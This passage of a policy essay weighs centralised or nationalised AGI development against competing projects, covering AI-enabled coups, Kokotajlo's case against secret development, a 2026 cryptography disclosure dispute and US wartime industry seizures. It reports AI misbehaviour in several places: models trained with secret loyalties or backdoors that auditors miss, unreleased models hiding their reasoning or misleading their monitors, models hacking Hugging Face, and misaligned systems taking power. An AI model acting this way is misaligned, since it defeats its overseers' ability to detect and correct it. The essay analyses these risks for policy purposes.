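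One reader of the essay objected that a monopolist would still want money, and that a project without rivals might be eager to sell its models because it could charge far more than they cost to run. The authors' side replied that the project could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the best ones to extend its lead. The reader agreed that the wish to hoard might outweigh the wish to sell. Hoarding can also happen under competition. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos while it had strong competitors, but the customers it turned away could expect one of those competitors to sell something similar before long.

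A merger would also tie AI development more closely to the president. Any AGI project will probably work with the government, but a president and a few senior officials can supervise only so much. If they had to divide their attention among four companies, each company would keep some independence. With a single project, officials could take part in daily decisions and the project could draw on the government's money and legal powers, which would leave the government and the project less able to check each other.

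The founders of a single project could counter some of these effects with rules, for instance by requiring it to let many companies sell its models. Davidson and Hadshar think such rules would protect people less reliably than competition does, because officials can abandon a policy when it becomes inconvenient, whereas a company that stops selling good models loses customers to its competitors. If a single project stopped selling them, it would lose some revenue, but no rival would overtake it.

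The paper mentions one case in which a merger might spread power more evenly across the world. If several American companies would otherwise leave China far behind, and a merger slowed American progress enough for China to keep up, neither country could dominate the other. The paper gives this possibility little weight because it depends on so many conditions.

### A tentative conclusion

Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They hold this view tentatively, and are more confident that nobody should be sure centralising would be good.

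Proponents of this argument expect only modest benefits from merging American companies' AI projects into a single government programme. Without a merger, the government could still limit reckless competition between the companies by regulating them, and could help several companies protect their models. China would probably respond to a merger by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the results.

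The paper also lists ways its argument could be wrong. Adequate security might be possible only for a single project. Governments might fail to regulate several companies well because the field is so new. China might lack the chips to speed up. Someone might also design a single project with robust checks, although its authors had not seen a convincing plan. They ask what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had become very powerful.

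They think the quality of the design matters more than the number of projects. A single project could be a monopoly run by a few people close to the president, or it could answer to several independent bodies and share its models widely. Several companies could operate under sound safety rules, or under rules that waste time and prevent nothing. Either arrangement needs a competent government to work well. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who favours a government project partly because he doubts that ordinary regulation can cope, since a government that cannot regulate four companies may not be able to run one project safely either.

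### From one project to a seizure of power

Concentrated power need not end in dictatorship, but Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how it might. They think AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking could help a very small group, or even one person, seize control of an established democracy.

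Until now, even dictators have needed people to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it, in what became known as the Saturday Night Massacre. This episode and soldiers' frequent refusals to join coups have been cited as evidence that human reluctance limits power.

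In the Nixon case, two officials refused to dismiss the prosecutor and left office, but a third dismissed him the same evening. The two departures still mattered because the public heard about them, and the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. An official who resigned from a secret AI programme might be unable to tell the public why.

AI could let leaders act without the cooperation of reluctant people. A president could replace civil servants with AI systems that put presidential orders first. During a crisis, an army might hurriedly buy robots designed to obey both the law and the commander-in-chief, before anyone had decided which should take priority when the two conflict. A human officer who doubts an order may stall, consult a lawyer or call a journalist, whereas every copy of a robot built to obey would carry it out.

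A few officials could also keep the most capable AI for themselves by restricting access on security grounds. In one invented scenario, the government centralises AI development and reserves the best hacking tools for the president and a small group of senior officials. When the legislature resists, the president uses the tools to hack the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law.

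That scenario requires an army made up largely of robots, which no country has. The authors also describe a slower route, in which a head of state uses superior AI to plan election campaigns, watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively, and removes the checks on presidential power one at a time. This route seems more plausible in an established democracy, because each step might look legal and there would be no single shocking order for people to refuse.

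There is little direct historical evidence about either route. By the paper's count, more than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but few happened in stable democracies. The paper argues that AI would remove some of the reasons coups are rare there, but nobody can check this claim against past cases.

According to Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, company executives or officials could try to seize power even if several developers had similar models. The report considers the risk significantly higher with a single project, and advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other dangers.

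### Secret loyalties

If a president openly demanded personally loyal AI, legislators and the press could object, but they might have nothing to object to if the loyalty were secret. In one scenario, the head of an AI project replaces its staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation trains the next, until secretly loyal systems are running military equipment. In a government project, senior officials might be able to give that first order.

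Researchers have already built simple versions of AIs with secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) notes that secret loyalties can be trained into openly downloadable models. Auditors who can see only a model's answers, not its internal workings, may miss them. The paper also mentions a frontier model in public use that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

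Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises that paper, explains that these loyalties may respond only to a particular trigger or operate in almost any situation, and may produce a fixed action or leave the model to choose one. A loyalty useful for a coup would probably have to be flexible in both respects, because nobody could specify every useful action in advance.

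Detection is improving too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identified properties that could help a scanner find backdoors in openly downloadable models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A flexible loyalty may be harder to find, because it does not have to depend on a particular input.

A government can also look for a secret loyalty by comparing models from rival developers. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, points out that someone who has corrupted one company's model has probably not corrupted all the others. A government that suspected one model could give the same task to Claude, Gemini and GPT and investigate any discrepancies. With a single project, there would be no comparable model to check against. If the project's own AI systems carried out the audit, they could have the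 same secret loyalty.

### How much do extra developers help?

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose each independent developer has a 30% chance of exposing a secret loyalty in a particular model. With four developers, the loyalty stays hidden only if all four miss it, so the chance of exposure rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The second developer adds 21 percentage points, the third 15 and the fourth 10, so each extra developer helps less than the one before.

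This calculation assumes that the developers' failures are unrelated. But developers hire from the same small group of specialists and use similar tests, so they may miss the same secret loyalties. Suppose that existing methods cannot detect half of all secret loyalties, and that each developer has a 60% chance of finding any of the others. Each developer would still find 30% overall. Four developers together would find 97% of the detectable loyalties, which is only 49% of the total.

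Secrecy rules could reduce the benefit further. If the model were classified and competitors could not examine it, each competitor's chance of noticing a problem might fall to 5%. With the original developer's chance still at 30%, the combined chance of exposure would be 40%, only ten percentage points higher than with one developer. The rules might instead let all four developers examine the model but require them to report to the same official. If that official suppressed half of their findings, the chance of exposure would fall from 76% to 38%.

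Having more developers also means more people who might plant a secret loyalty in a model. Suppose any given project has a 10% chance of containing a secretly loyal model, and a single project has a 7% chance of containing one that nobody exposes. With four projects, the chance that at least one contains an unexposed loyalty is about 9%, even if their checks are fully independent. On these figures, having several projects slightly raises the risk of a hidden loyalty but limits the damage it can do. A corrupt model at one company would face three others outside its owner's control. If there were only one project, its corrupt model might end up running every important system.

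Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that, in a fierce race between companies, a chief executive could more easily justify skipping the internal controls that would stop someone from tampering with a model.

### Several companies may answer to one government

Separate companies may be less independent than they appear. If four companies need the same agency's permission to train a model, and rely on it for contracts and security clearances, one official may be able to influence all four. A reader of the essay expected a similar arrangement, in which the government would not merge the companies, because bureaucracy would slow them down, but a federal agent could visit each one and insist on hearing about every important decision.

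Another reader argued that regulation strict enough to stop a race would itself be a form of centralisation, because one body would decide who could train which models and when. One author replied that they call a system centralised only if a single project does all the pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of a model's training. By that definition, a system of four heavily regulated companies running separate projects is not centralised.

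The distinction is useful because staff at four companies could still examine one another's models, and each company could take the government to court. But it does little to show who could refuse a government's requests, which depends on the regulator's powers. Companies remain free to refuse if the regulator can only forbid dangerous training runs, but not if it can also dictate how they use their models.

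When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could still ask other suppliers. Having several suppliers limits a government only if enough of them refuse, or if the one that refuses has something the others lack.

### Private power may concentrate anyway

If private companies are heading towards the same concentration of power, a merger would make less difference. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an oligopoly in which five companies control the most important models, because few others can afford the computing power. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), complains that a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier and which research they may pursue. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, which universities cannot afford.

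Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy that let its product silently give worse answers to people who appeared to be using it to train competing systems. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy. The episode shows how much a company can decide on its own, but also that outside criticism can change those decisions. Anthropic's critics could speak publicly, and its customers could switch to another company.

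Cotra warns that a company could also become dominant without any help from the state. In *New 80k problem profile*, a summary of her later article on extreme power concentration, Hadshar agrees that automation might give one developer a huge lead. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, which would make it much harder to check its models against a rival's. In that case, the choice would be between a dominant company and a dominant government project.

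Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives reasons to prefer the government project if the first AGI project became so powerful that it was in effect a world government. Company boards were not designed to exercise political power, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore them. Democratic governments have more experience of governing and more legitimacy. A project shared by several democracies would be safer still, because the others could resist if one of them became authoritarian.

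The note applies this reasoning only to the world-government scenario and does not claim that a government-led project would be best overall. It also points out that a private company is less likely to become a world government, because its own government can monitor it and take control by force, while no higher authority can do the same to a government project. But a government that waited until a company had become dangerous would probably act in haste and without its allies, and so create the kind of single-country project that the note considers worse.

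### If AI takeover is the greater danger

Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%, and they doubt that a merger would reduce it much. People who disagree on either point may reach a different conclusion.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that a merger would halve the chance of an AI takeover, and that a takeover and a permanent dictatorship would be equally bad. For someone who thinks a takeover has a 10% chance without the merger, the merger removes five percentage points of risk, so it would do more harm than good if it raised the risk of dictatorship by six points. For someone who puts that chance at 50%, the merger removes 25 points, and the same six-point increase would be worth accepting.

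A reader of the essay argued that fewer projects might be safer, comparing building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both safe and dangerous systems. One dangerous system could cause a catastrophe that the safe ones could not prevent, so on this argument the world should build as few as possible. If each project has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of four does is about 19%.

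The reader applied similar arithmetic to theft. A spy might have a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project, but only a 33% chance at each of three less tempting ones. The chance of at least one theft would be 70%. Having several independent projects therefore raises the chance of accidents and thefts in the same way that it raises the chance of exposing a secret loyalty.

One of the essay's defenders, apparently Davidson, replied that more projects also give more chances of success. A single laboratory might find a reliable way to align AI, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training creates dangerous systems, and either could change how everyone else behaves. The reader doubted that companies would give such valuable research to their competitors. The defender accepted that the balance could shift once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

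They returned to the subject after several companies had released models that lied to users and many customers had kept using them. The defender was now more worried about racing and thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six. The invented figures above give some support to this view, since the second project adds the most to the chance of exposure, while each further project adds another chance of an accident.

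The dangers of a coup and an AI takeover also overlap. A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post of the 2025 report, argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it to do so and could not easily use people to keep it under control. A misaligned system might then take power for itself. Anyone who mainly fears an AI takeover therefore has another reason to care who runs a single project and what those people can order it to do.

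### Is a single project inevitable?

Some people favour an early merger because they think one is coming anyway and an early start would allow time to design it well. Davidson and Hadshar agree that it would be better to start on a good version soon if a merger were certain, but they do not think it is.

Some argue that a single AGI project is inevitable because training will become too expensive for more than one developer. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of projects, though not necessarily to one. If AGI brought in more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the market equally and both make a profit. With training costs of $100 billion and total revenue of $250 billion, each would earn $125 billion and make a profit of $25 billion. A monopoly would avoid paying for training twice, but competition might produce enough innovation to justify the extra cost,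 and antitrust law discourages monopolies.

Another argument is that AI will begin to improve itself and give the leading project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world. The paper treats this danger as very serious but suggests that governments could prevent it. They could impose outside oversight and require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also require it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power, which accounts for better methods as well as more chips.

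They believe such measures could make the risk very low if governments implemented them well. Doing so would be hard, because a government would have to impose them before the leader became powerful enough to resist, and might not know how much time it had.

The last argument is that national security will force the government to take charge. Davidson and Hadshar agree that the government will want to be heavily involved, but contracts and partnerships could give it a large role without a merger, as they have so far in the United States.

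## The argument that secret development is unsafe and undemocratic

A government that works closely with AI companies will want some of the work kept secret, whether or not it merges them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks this secrecy would itself be dangerous. He made the case in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025).

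### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo sees a good chance that someone will train AGI before 2030. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, which is a stricter definition than most. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after developing it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and attempts to shut them down. In the meantime they would use the system to automate their own research. Automation would also make the secret easier to keep, since the project would need fewer people than earlier secret projects such as Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China.

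If development were secret, only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the newest system was aligned. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. Engineers might propose retraining a system so that they could monitor its thinking, which would cause a long delay and make the model weaker. Someone would have to judge whether a model that had behaved well so far was only pretending. The people making these decisions would want to win a race, and they would have a motive to believe that the alignment methods had worked because they had approved them.

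Developers can fix the alignment failures they can see, but in some failures the system tries to stop them from noticing. Kokotajlo thinks that once a system is more capable than its developers and has wide access to their computers, a single concealed failure could be catastrophic, and he expects a hurried project to produce several. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned. His rough percentages for the different kinds of failure do not match his own list of kinds and add up to 95%, so they are little help in judging how likely this is.

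Kokotajlo's argument also covers the case in which alignment succeeds. A handful of people would control an obedient superhuman system, and they would have chosen its goals without asking anyone else. He doesn't assume that they would be villains. Leaders who had made reckless decisions along the way might fear being put on trial if they gave up power, and might ask their AI systems how to avoid prosecution.

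He used to oppose openness because he thought it would start a race that the most careless or ruthless developer would win. He now believes the race is happening anyway. He also believes China's government would learn about an AGI project through spying even if American voters did not, much as Soviet spies reported on the atomic bomb while most of Congress knew nothing about it. His argument is more convincing about China than about other developers, because a smaller American company has no intelligence service and could learn from a public announcement which line of research was worth copying.

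Kokotajlo's compromise is to keep the model weights secret and publish much of the rest. Once a company's internal models passed a set score, it would publish their results on every important test. It would also publish a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the system does not endanger the public, and let its staff criticise the document without permission. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the company's internal models.

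Kokotajlo estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. If the inside team had 30 members, 10,000 outsiders would outnumber it by more than 300 to one, although many would work part-time and none could inspect the weights. People who see only a model's answers can miss a hidden disposition, so outsiders would be least useful against the failures that he is most worried about. He concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions and says he is not confident in the argument as a whole.

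### Which steps need a government

Most of this could happen inside a private company without government involvement. A chief executive can limit knowledge of a new model to a few dozen staff, dismiss their warnings under pressure from competitors, and choose the model's goals. Many of Kokotajlo's proposals are for companies, and the first is that their chief executives publicly promise not to train AGI in secret.

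He argues that whistleblowers would fail because the government would side with the company. If a company hid AGI from the president, an employee might tell the White House, which could shut the project down. The company's leaders would therefore brief the president early and ask for help in keeping the technology from China. The president would then regard anyone who exposed the project as a traitor, and the White House could help silence or discredit that person. The president would also lack the expertise to judge the safety case, and would hesitate to consult many outsiders because any of them might leak.

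Kokotajlo's argument is against secret development, whether by a government or a company. A government laboratory that published its test results and safety case would meet most of his demands. The argument bears on nationalisation because government programmes can be much more secret than private ones. A company can enforce secrecy with contracts and dismissals, while a government can also classify the work and prosecute people who disclose it.

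### What classification removes

In a classified programme, the public would lose the test results and incident reports that companies now publish. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A week earlier it had issued a report on a July incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner. Such documents would instead go to officials and perhaps to a few members of Congress. The government could release edited versions, but outsiders could not tell what it had cut.

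Outside scientists would also lose the chance to repeat the work. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anyone with the code can test an attack that recovers a secret key within hours. Subtler results need expert readers even when a computer has checked the proof, because someone has to confirm that the proven theorem is the one that matters. Classification would leave that job to the few experts with security clearances.

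Secrecy might exclude some of the people who did the research. Reuters reported on 6 December 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, was considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold clearances for sensitive work on cryptography. According to one source in the story, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own findings. AI companies employ specialists from all over the world, so they would have to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans.

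Employees would also lose their lawful route to the press. US law protects many federal employees who give a reporter evidence of wrongdoing, but not if the evidence is classified. The engineer in the Heron example could still use the official channels, but the public would hear about the problem only if someone with the authority to declassify the information did so.

Finally, voters might not know that officials were making a decision. People accept much secrecy about defence. They don't know where the navy's submarines are, but they know that the submarines exist, roughly what they cost and which politicians support them, and they can vote on that basis. If a government secretly decided to let an AI system run part of the police or the army, voters couldn't object until it was in use, and perhaps not even then.

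### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The best reply to Kokotajlo is that some facts are dangerous to publish. For example, in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the methods they used and the exact timing of the discoveries. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

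Withholding the methods was reasonable. The flaws are in the mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them. Banks, browser makers and governments have to move to different algorithms, which takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI had not expected to finish moving their own systems for several years, and have now brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods would have let attackers start work while most of the world still relied on the weaker algorithms.

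Kokotajlo's plan for outside access would have been risky here. If 10,000 researchers had been able to use the models that found the weaknesses, any of them could have tried to make a model find those weaknesses again. Monitoring would have caught some attempts but perhaps not all. The companies instead tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to internal models as well as commercial ones.

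Anthropic had been more open when nothing in use was at risk. Its July attacks affected no working system. On 30 November it published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, and outside cryptographers judged the results interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) contrasts this with the unpublished findings, which outsiders could not assess. Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, understood that the people who knew the details were sworn to secrecy.

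Vague warnings also did harm. On 2 December the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, citing private disclosures from AI companies, but nobody would say which algorithms were weak. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described increasingly dire speculation in the absence of details. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that officials had briefed, advised people to assume that both main methods of securing web traffic were affected. A former NSA official said that people were reading too much into the warnings. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value. Soghoian feared that panic would push organisations into rushed upgrades that took important systems down.

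Naming the weak algorithms would have reassured people who used other ones and shown everyone else what to replace first. It would also have shown attackers where to look, which helps them more if they have a capable AI system to do the searching. According to Geo News, some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." If the estimates are right, publishing the names could have been dangerous, but keeping them secret may not have given defenders much time.

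### Secrecy about methods, capabilities, rules and decisions

The reasons for hiding an attack method do not automatically justify hiding what a model can do. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its critical threshold, it let only trusted testers use the model's most powerful cyber capabilities, so the public learned about the danger without getting the means to cause it. The joint statement on cryptography similarly revealed that unreleased models could help to find cryptographic weaknesses, but not how. Rivals learn from such announcements that the goal is achievable, but voters and anyone responsible for a computer network also learn that they need to prepare.

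There is even less reason to keep the rules secret. Knowing that researchers need a clearance to study a cipher would not help anyone break it. Besides clearances, the NSA was considering limits on what customers could do with commercial models and a requirement that it see significant code-breaking results first. The public knows this only because two people spoke to Reuters anonymously. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The administration has also refused to release its framework for testing frontier models.

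Officials have kept individual decisions secret too. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". He thought the caution was smart but could not say why the government hid it.

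Even basic facts about the NSA's request remain uncertain. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, Anthropic as early as October, but VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it.

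Announcing the pause in October would have revealed to every foreign intelligence service that Anthropic had probably found something, which was a good reason to hide it. That reason mostly disappeared on 2 December, when the NSA issued its own warning. Officials could then have confirmed the pause and published the proposed rules without revealing anything about the mathematics.

This episode partly fits Kokotajlo's forecast, since the companies and the government talked privately for months and the NSA tried to restrict the work to a small group. But he expected the White House to protect a secret project from anyone who wanted to stop it, whereas here officials asked the companies to stop. When work is secret, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the people involved are being cautious or reckless.

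It also matters who decides what stays secret. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research. An elected government has a better claim to make that decision than a company. But the NSA has a conflict of interest, because a weakness in widely used encryption both endangers Americans and helps the agency read foreign messages. The US government decides whether to disclose security flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Soghoian considers this process tilted towards secrecy and doubts that it covers flaws in the mathematics of encryption. He thinks people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in such decisions.

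Independent experts could help without making the methods public. Schneier (2026) noted in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, plans to assess cryptographic results discovered by AI. He stressed that a result can astonish cryptographers and still be far from breaking real traffic. If the companies and the government showed such a group their withheld findings, it could publish a verdict on how serious the findings were without revealing the details.

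### Private laboratories are already secretive

Supporters of a government project can also reply that the public knows little about private laboratories today. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Several employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

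This is close to what Kokotajlo described, and it happened without nationalisation. A few people inside two companies were weighing risks to everyone else, and the public heard about it from anonymous employees. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases. Outsiders cannot reliably check whether either company is being careful enough with models the public cannot use.

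The companies have not hidden everything about these models, though. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, so anyone could see roughly how capable the model was. Kokotajlo underestimated how much companies would want to show off. OpenAI also published a report on the Hugging Face hack, even though unreleased models were responsible for it. Companies that sell to the public and want investors' money have reasons to advertise their successes and explain accidents that others have noticed, but they have less reason to report a danger that nobody outside has seen.

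Competitors can check one another to some extent. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for problems their own tests might have missed, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model was better aligned with safety goals than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse in simulated misuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Both companies published their findings, including the unflattering ones. But they tested only publicly released models, not the kind of unreleased model that now worries their staff.

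Private companies can also disagree with the government in public. In their statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI backed the NSA's call for faster upgrades but defended testing models for such weaknesses and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. The head of a classified project could make these arguments to superiors but would need their permission to make them to anyone else.

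Secrecy at private AI companies is a serious problem, but a government can reduce it by requiring them to publish test results and report incidents. Forcing disclosure from a classified project would be harder, because the government keeping the information secret would also be expected to order its release.

### Four questions that divide the two sides

Much of the disagreement about state control depends on four questions that past and present programmes can help to answer.

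Aschenbrenner expects companies to return to civilian products once the dangerous period is over. A temporary government takeover is much easier to defend than a permanent one, but officials may find reasons to keep their emergency powers.

Secrecy may outlast the reason for it. For example, the case for withholding a code-breaking method weakens as people replace the vulnerable algorithms. If officials release information once it is harmless, the public learns about a secret programme late, but otherwise voters may never learn enough to judge it.

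Power may become concentrated and secret even without public ownership. The NSA appears to have halted research at private companies through requests the public did not know about. If governments can do this routinely, keeping AI companies private will protect people less than opponents of nationalisation hope.

Commentators disagree about whether checks can hold once a programme becomes powerful. Aschenbrenner trusts courts, legislatures and the military chain of command more than company boards. Kokotajlo expects a president to side with the project's leaders against whistleblowers, and Davidson and Hadshar have not yet seen a convincing plan to stop a single project from ignoring its own rules.

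## Do emergency takeovers end? US industry seizures since 1917

The US government took over private industries in two world wars, the Korean War and a financial crisis. Nearly all of the best-known takeovers ended, some within weeks and others after several years. This supports Aschenbrenner's expectation that AI companies would return to ordinary business after an emergency. But a few lasted for decades, and others left their industries with less competition.

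| Case | Legal authority | Who gained control | What the public could see | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917–1920 | Army funding law of 1916 | A federal agency under the Treasury secretary | Rates, wages and the deficit | Owners took the lines back on 1 March 1920 |
| Telegraph and telephone, 1918–1919 | Joint resolution of Congress, July 1918 | The postmaster general | Rates, orders and court cases | Congress repealed the power after a year |
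| Radio, from 1917 | Radio Act of 1912 | The Navy | Station closures and, later, hearings in Congress | Congress refused permanent control; a new company, RCA, took over the largest private firm's assets |
| Montgomery Ward, 1944–1945 | War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 | The Commerce and War Departments | Presidential orders, press coverage and court cases | President Truman returned the stores |
| Steel, 1952 | The president's own claimed powers | The commerce secretary | Truman's speech and the court case | The Supreme Court ruled against him after 55 days |
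| AIG, 2008–2012 | Federal Reserve emergency lending powers | Three trustees | The size of the stake and the loans | The Treasury sold its shares |
| General Motors, 2009–2013 | Bank rescue fund and a bankruptcy court | The Treasury, with 60.8% of the shares | The restructuring, the stake and the final loss | The Treasury sold its shares |

### The railways and their contented owners

In 1917 the railways employed two million people and made up about a twelfth of the American economy. Wartime traffic to the Atlantic ports brought them close to collapse, and President Wilson took control of them in late December. Hanna notes in *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009* that the owners did not challenge the takeover in court, partly because the government promised them their average operating income from three prosperous years.

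The Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, ran the railways. He increased wages to prevent strikes and raised rates by 28%, but the railways still ran a large deficit. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) explains that after the armistice neither the companies nor the unions were in a hurry to end an arrangement that had been generous to both. Businesses that shipped goods by rail wanted it to end. The unions proposed that the state buy the railways, and the Senate passed a bill to merge them into a single company, but neither plan became law. Wilson announced that he would return the railways on 1 March 1920, which forced Congress to settle the terms.

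The railroad owners went back to a more protected market. The Transportation Act of 1920 guaranteed them a 5.5% return for two years and let them pool their traffic if regulators agreed. It also created a board to settle labour disputes.

### Burleson takes the wires

Albert Burleson, Wilson's postmaster general, had wanted the Post Office to own the telegraph and telephone since 1913. By then the United States was the only major country without a publicly owned telephone system. Britain's Post Office had bought the country's telegraph companies in 1870, and the network remained publicly owned for 114 years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office*.

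The war gave Burleson a chance to win government control of the wires. In the summer of 1918 telegraph operators were threatening to strike, and he told Congress that a stoppage could harm military preparations. He also argued that government control would stop spies from using the wires. The House committee heard only Burleson and the secretaries of war and the navy, all known supporters of permanent public ownership. During the debate, Representative Martin Madden conceded that no member would refuse Wilson a power he said he needed to win the war. The House voted in favour by 222 to 4.

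Wilson had promised to use the power only if there was a telegraph strike. The union called its strike off, but he took control anyway, six days after signing the resolution. The resolution did set one firm limit by requiring control to end once a peace treaty was ratified.

The Post Office had never run a telephone network, so Burleson told the companies' managers to stay in their jobs. He came to rely on Theodore Vail, president of AT&T, the largest telephone company. Under their contract, the government maintained AT&T's dividend of $8 a share and covered the company's losses.

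Burleson also used his position to reduce competition. AT&T had promised the Justice Department in 1913 that it would stop buying its direct competitors. Burleson told telephone companies to plan mergers wherever the public wanted them and the terms were fair, and he approved 34 mergers. A week after the armistice, he took over the undersea cables and ordered the telegraph companies to operate as one. When the Commercial Cable Company refused to combine operations with its chief rival, Western Union, he removed its officers, directors and owners from any role in running it. He completed the removals in March 1919, four months after the fighting had stopped.

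He introduced an installation charge of up to $15 and raised long-distance and local rates. Regulators in ten states won injunctions against some of the increases, but the Supreme Court overturned the injunctions by eight votes to one on 2 June 1919. It held that Congress's war powers were broad enough to let the federal government set the price of local calls.

Opposition from telephone users and unions ended the takeover. Customers had expected public ownership to make calls cheaper. The unions turned against Burleson after he opposed a strike by New England operators in April 1919. AT&T asked for its property back in May. Even James Aswell, the congressman who had sponsored the takeover, said he owed the public an apology if government control meant higher rates. Congress passed a repeal, and the companies regained their wires at midnight on 31 July 1919. The government owed AT&T about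 $13 million for the year's losses, and the company forgave $4 million of that.

AT&T kept its installation charge and faced less competition over time. Its share of the country's telephones had fallen below half in 1907 but reached 80% by 1934. Janson and Yoo think Burleson was more responsible for this than Vail was. Thirty-four mergers seem too few to explain such a large change, since Wisconsin alone had about a thousand independent telephone companies. Burleson probably contributed more by making monopoly respectable as government policy.

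### Burleson's control of the mail lasted longer

Burleson already had power over what Americans could read, because the Espionage Act of June 1917 let him bar publications from the post if he judged that they obstructed the war. *When ‘fake news’ was banned* (Hochschild, 2020) describes how Burleson told postmasters to look for anything that might "embarrass or hamper the Government in conducting the war". When members of Congress asked what this covered, he answered that telling them would be "incompatible with the public interest".

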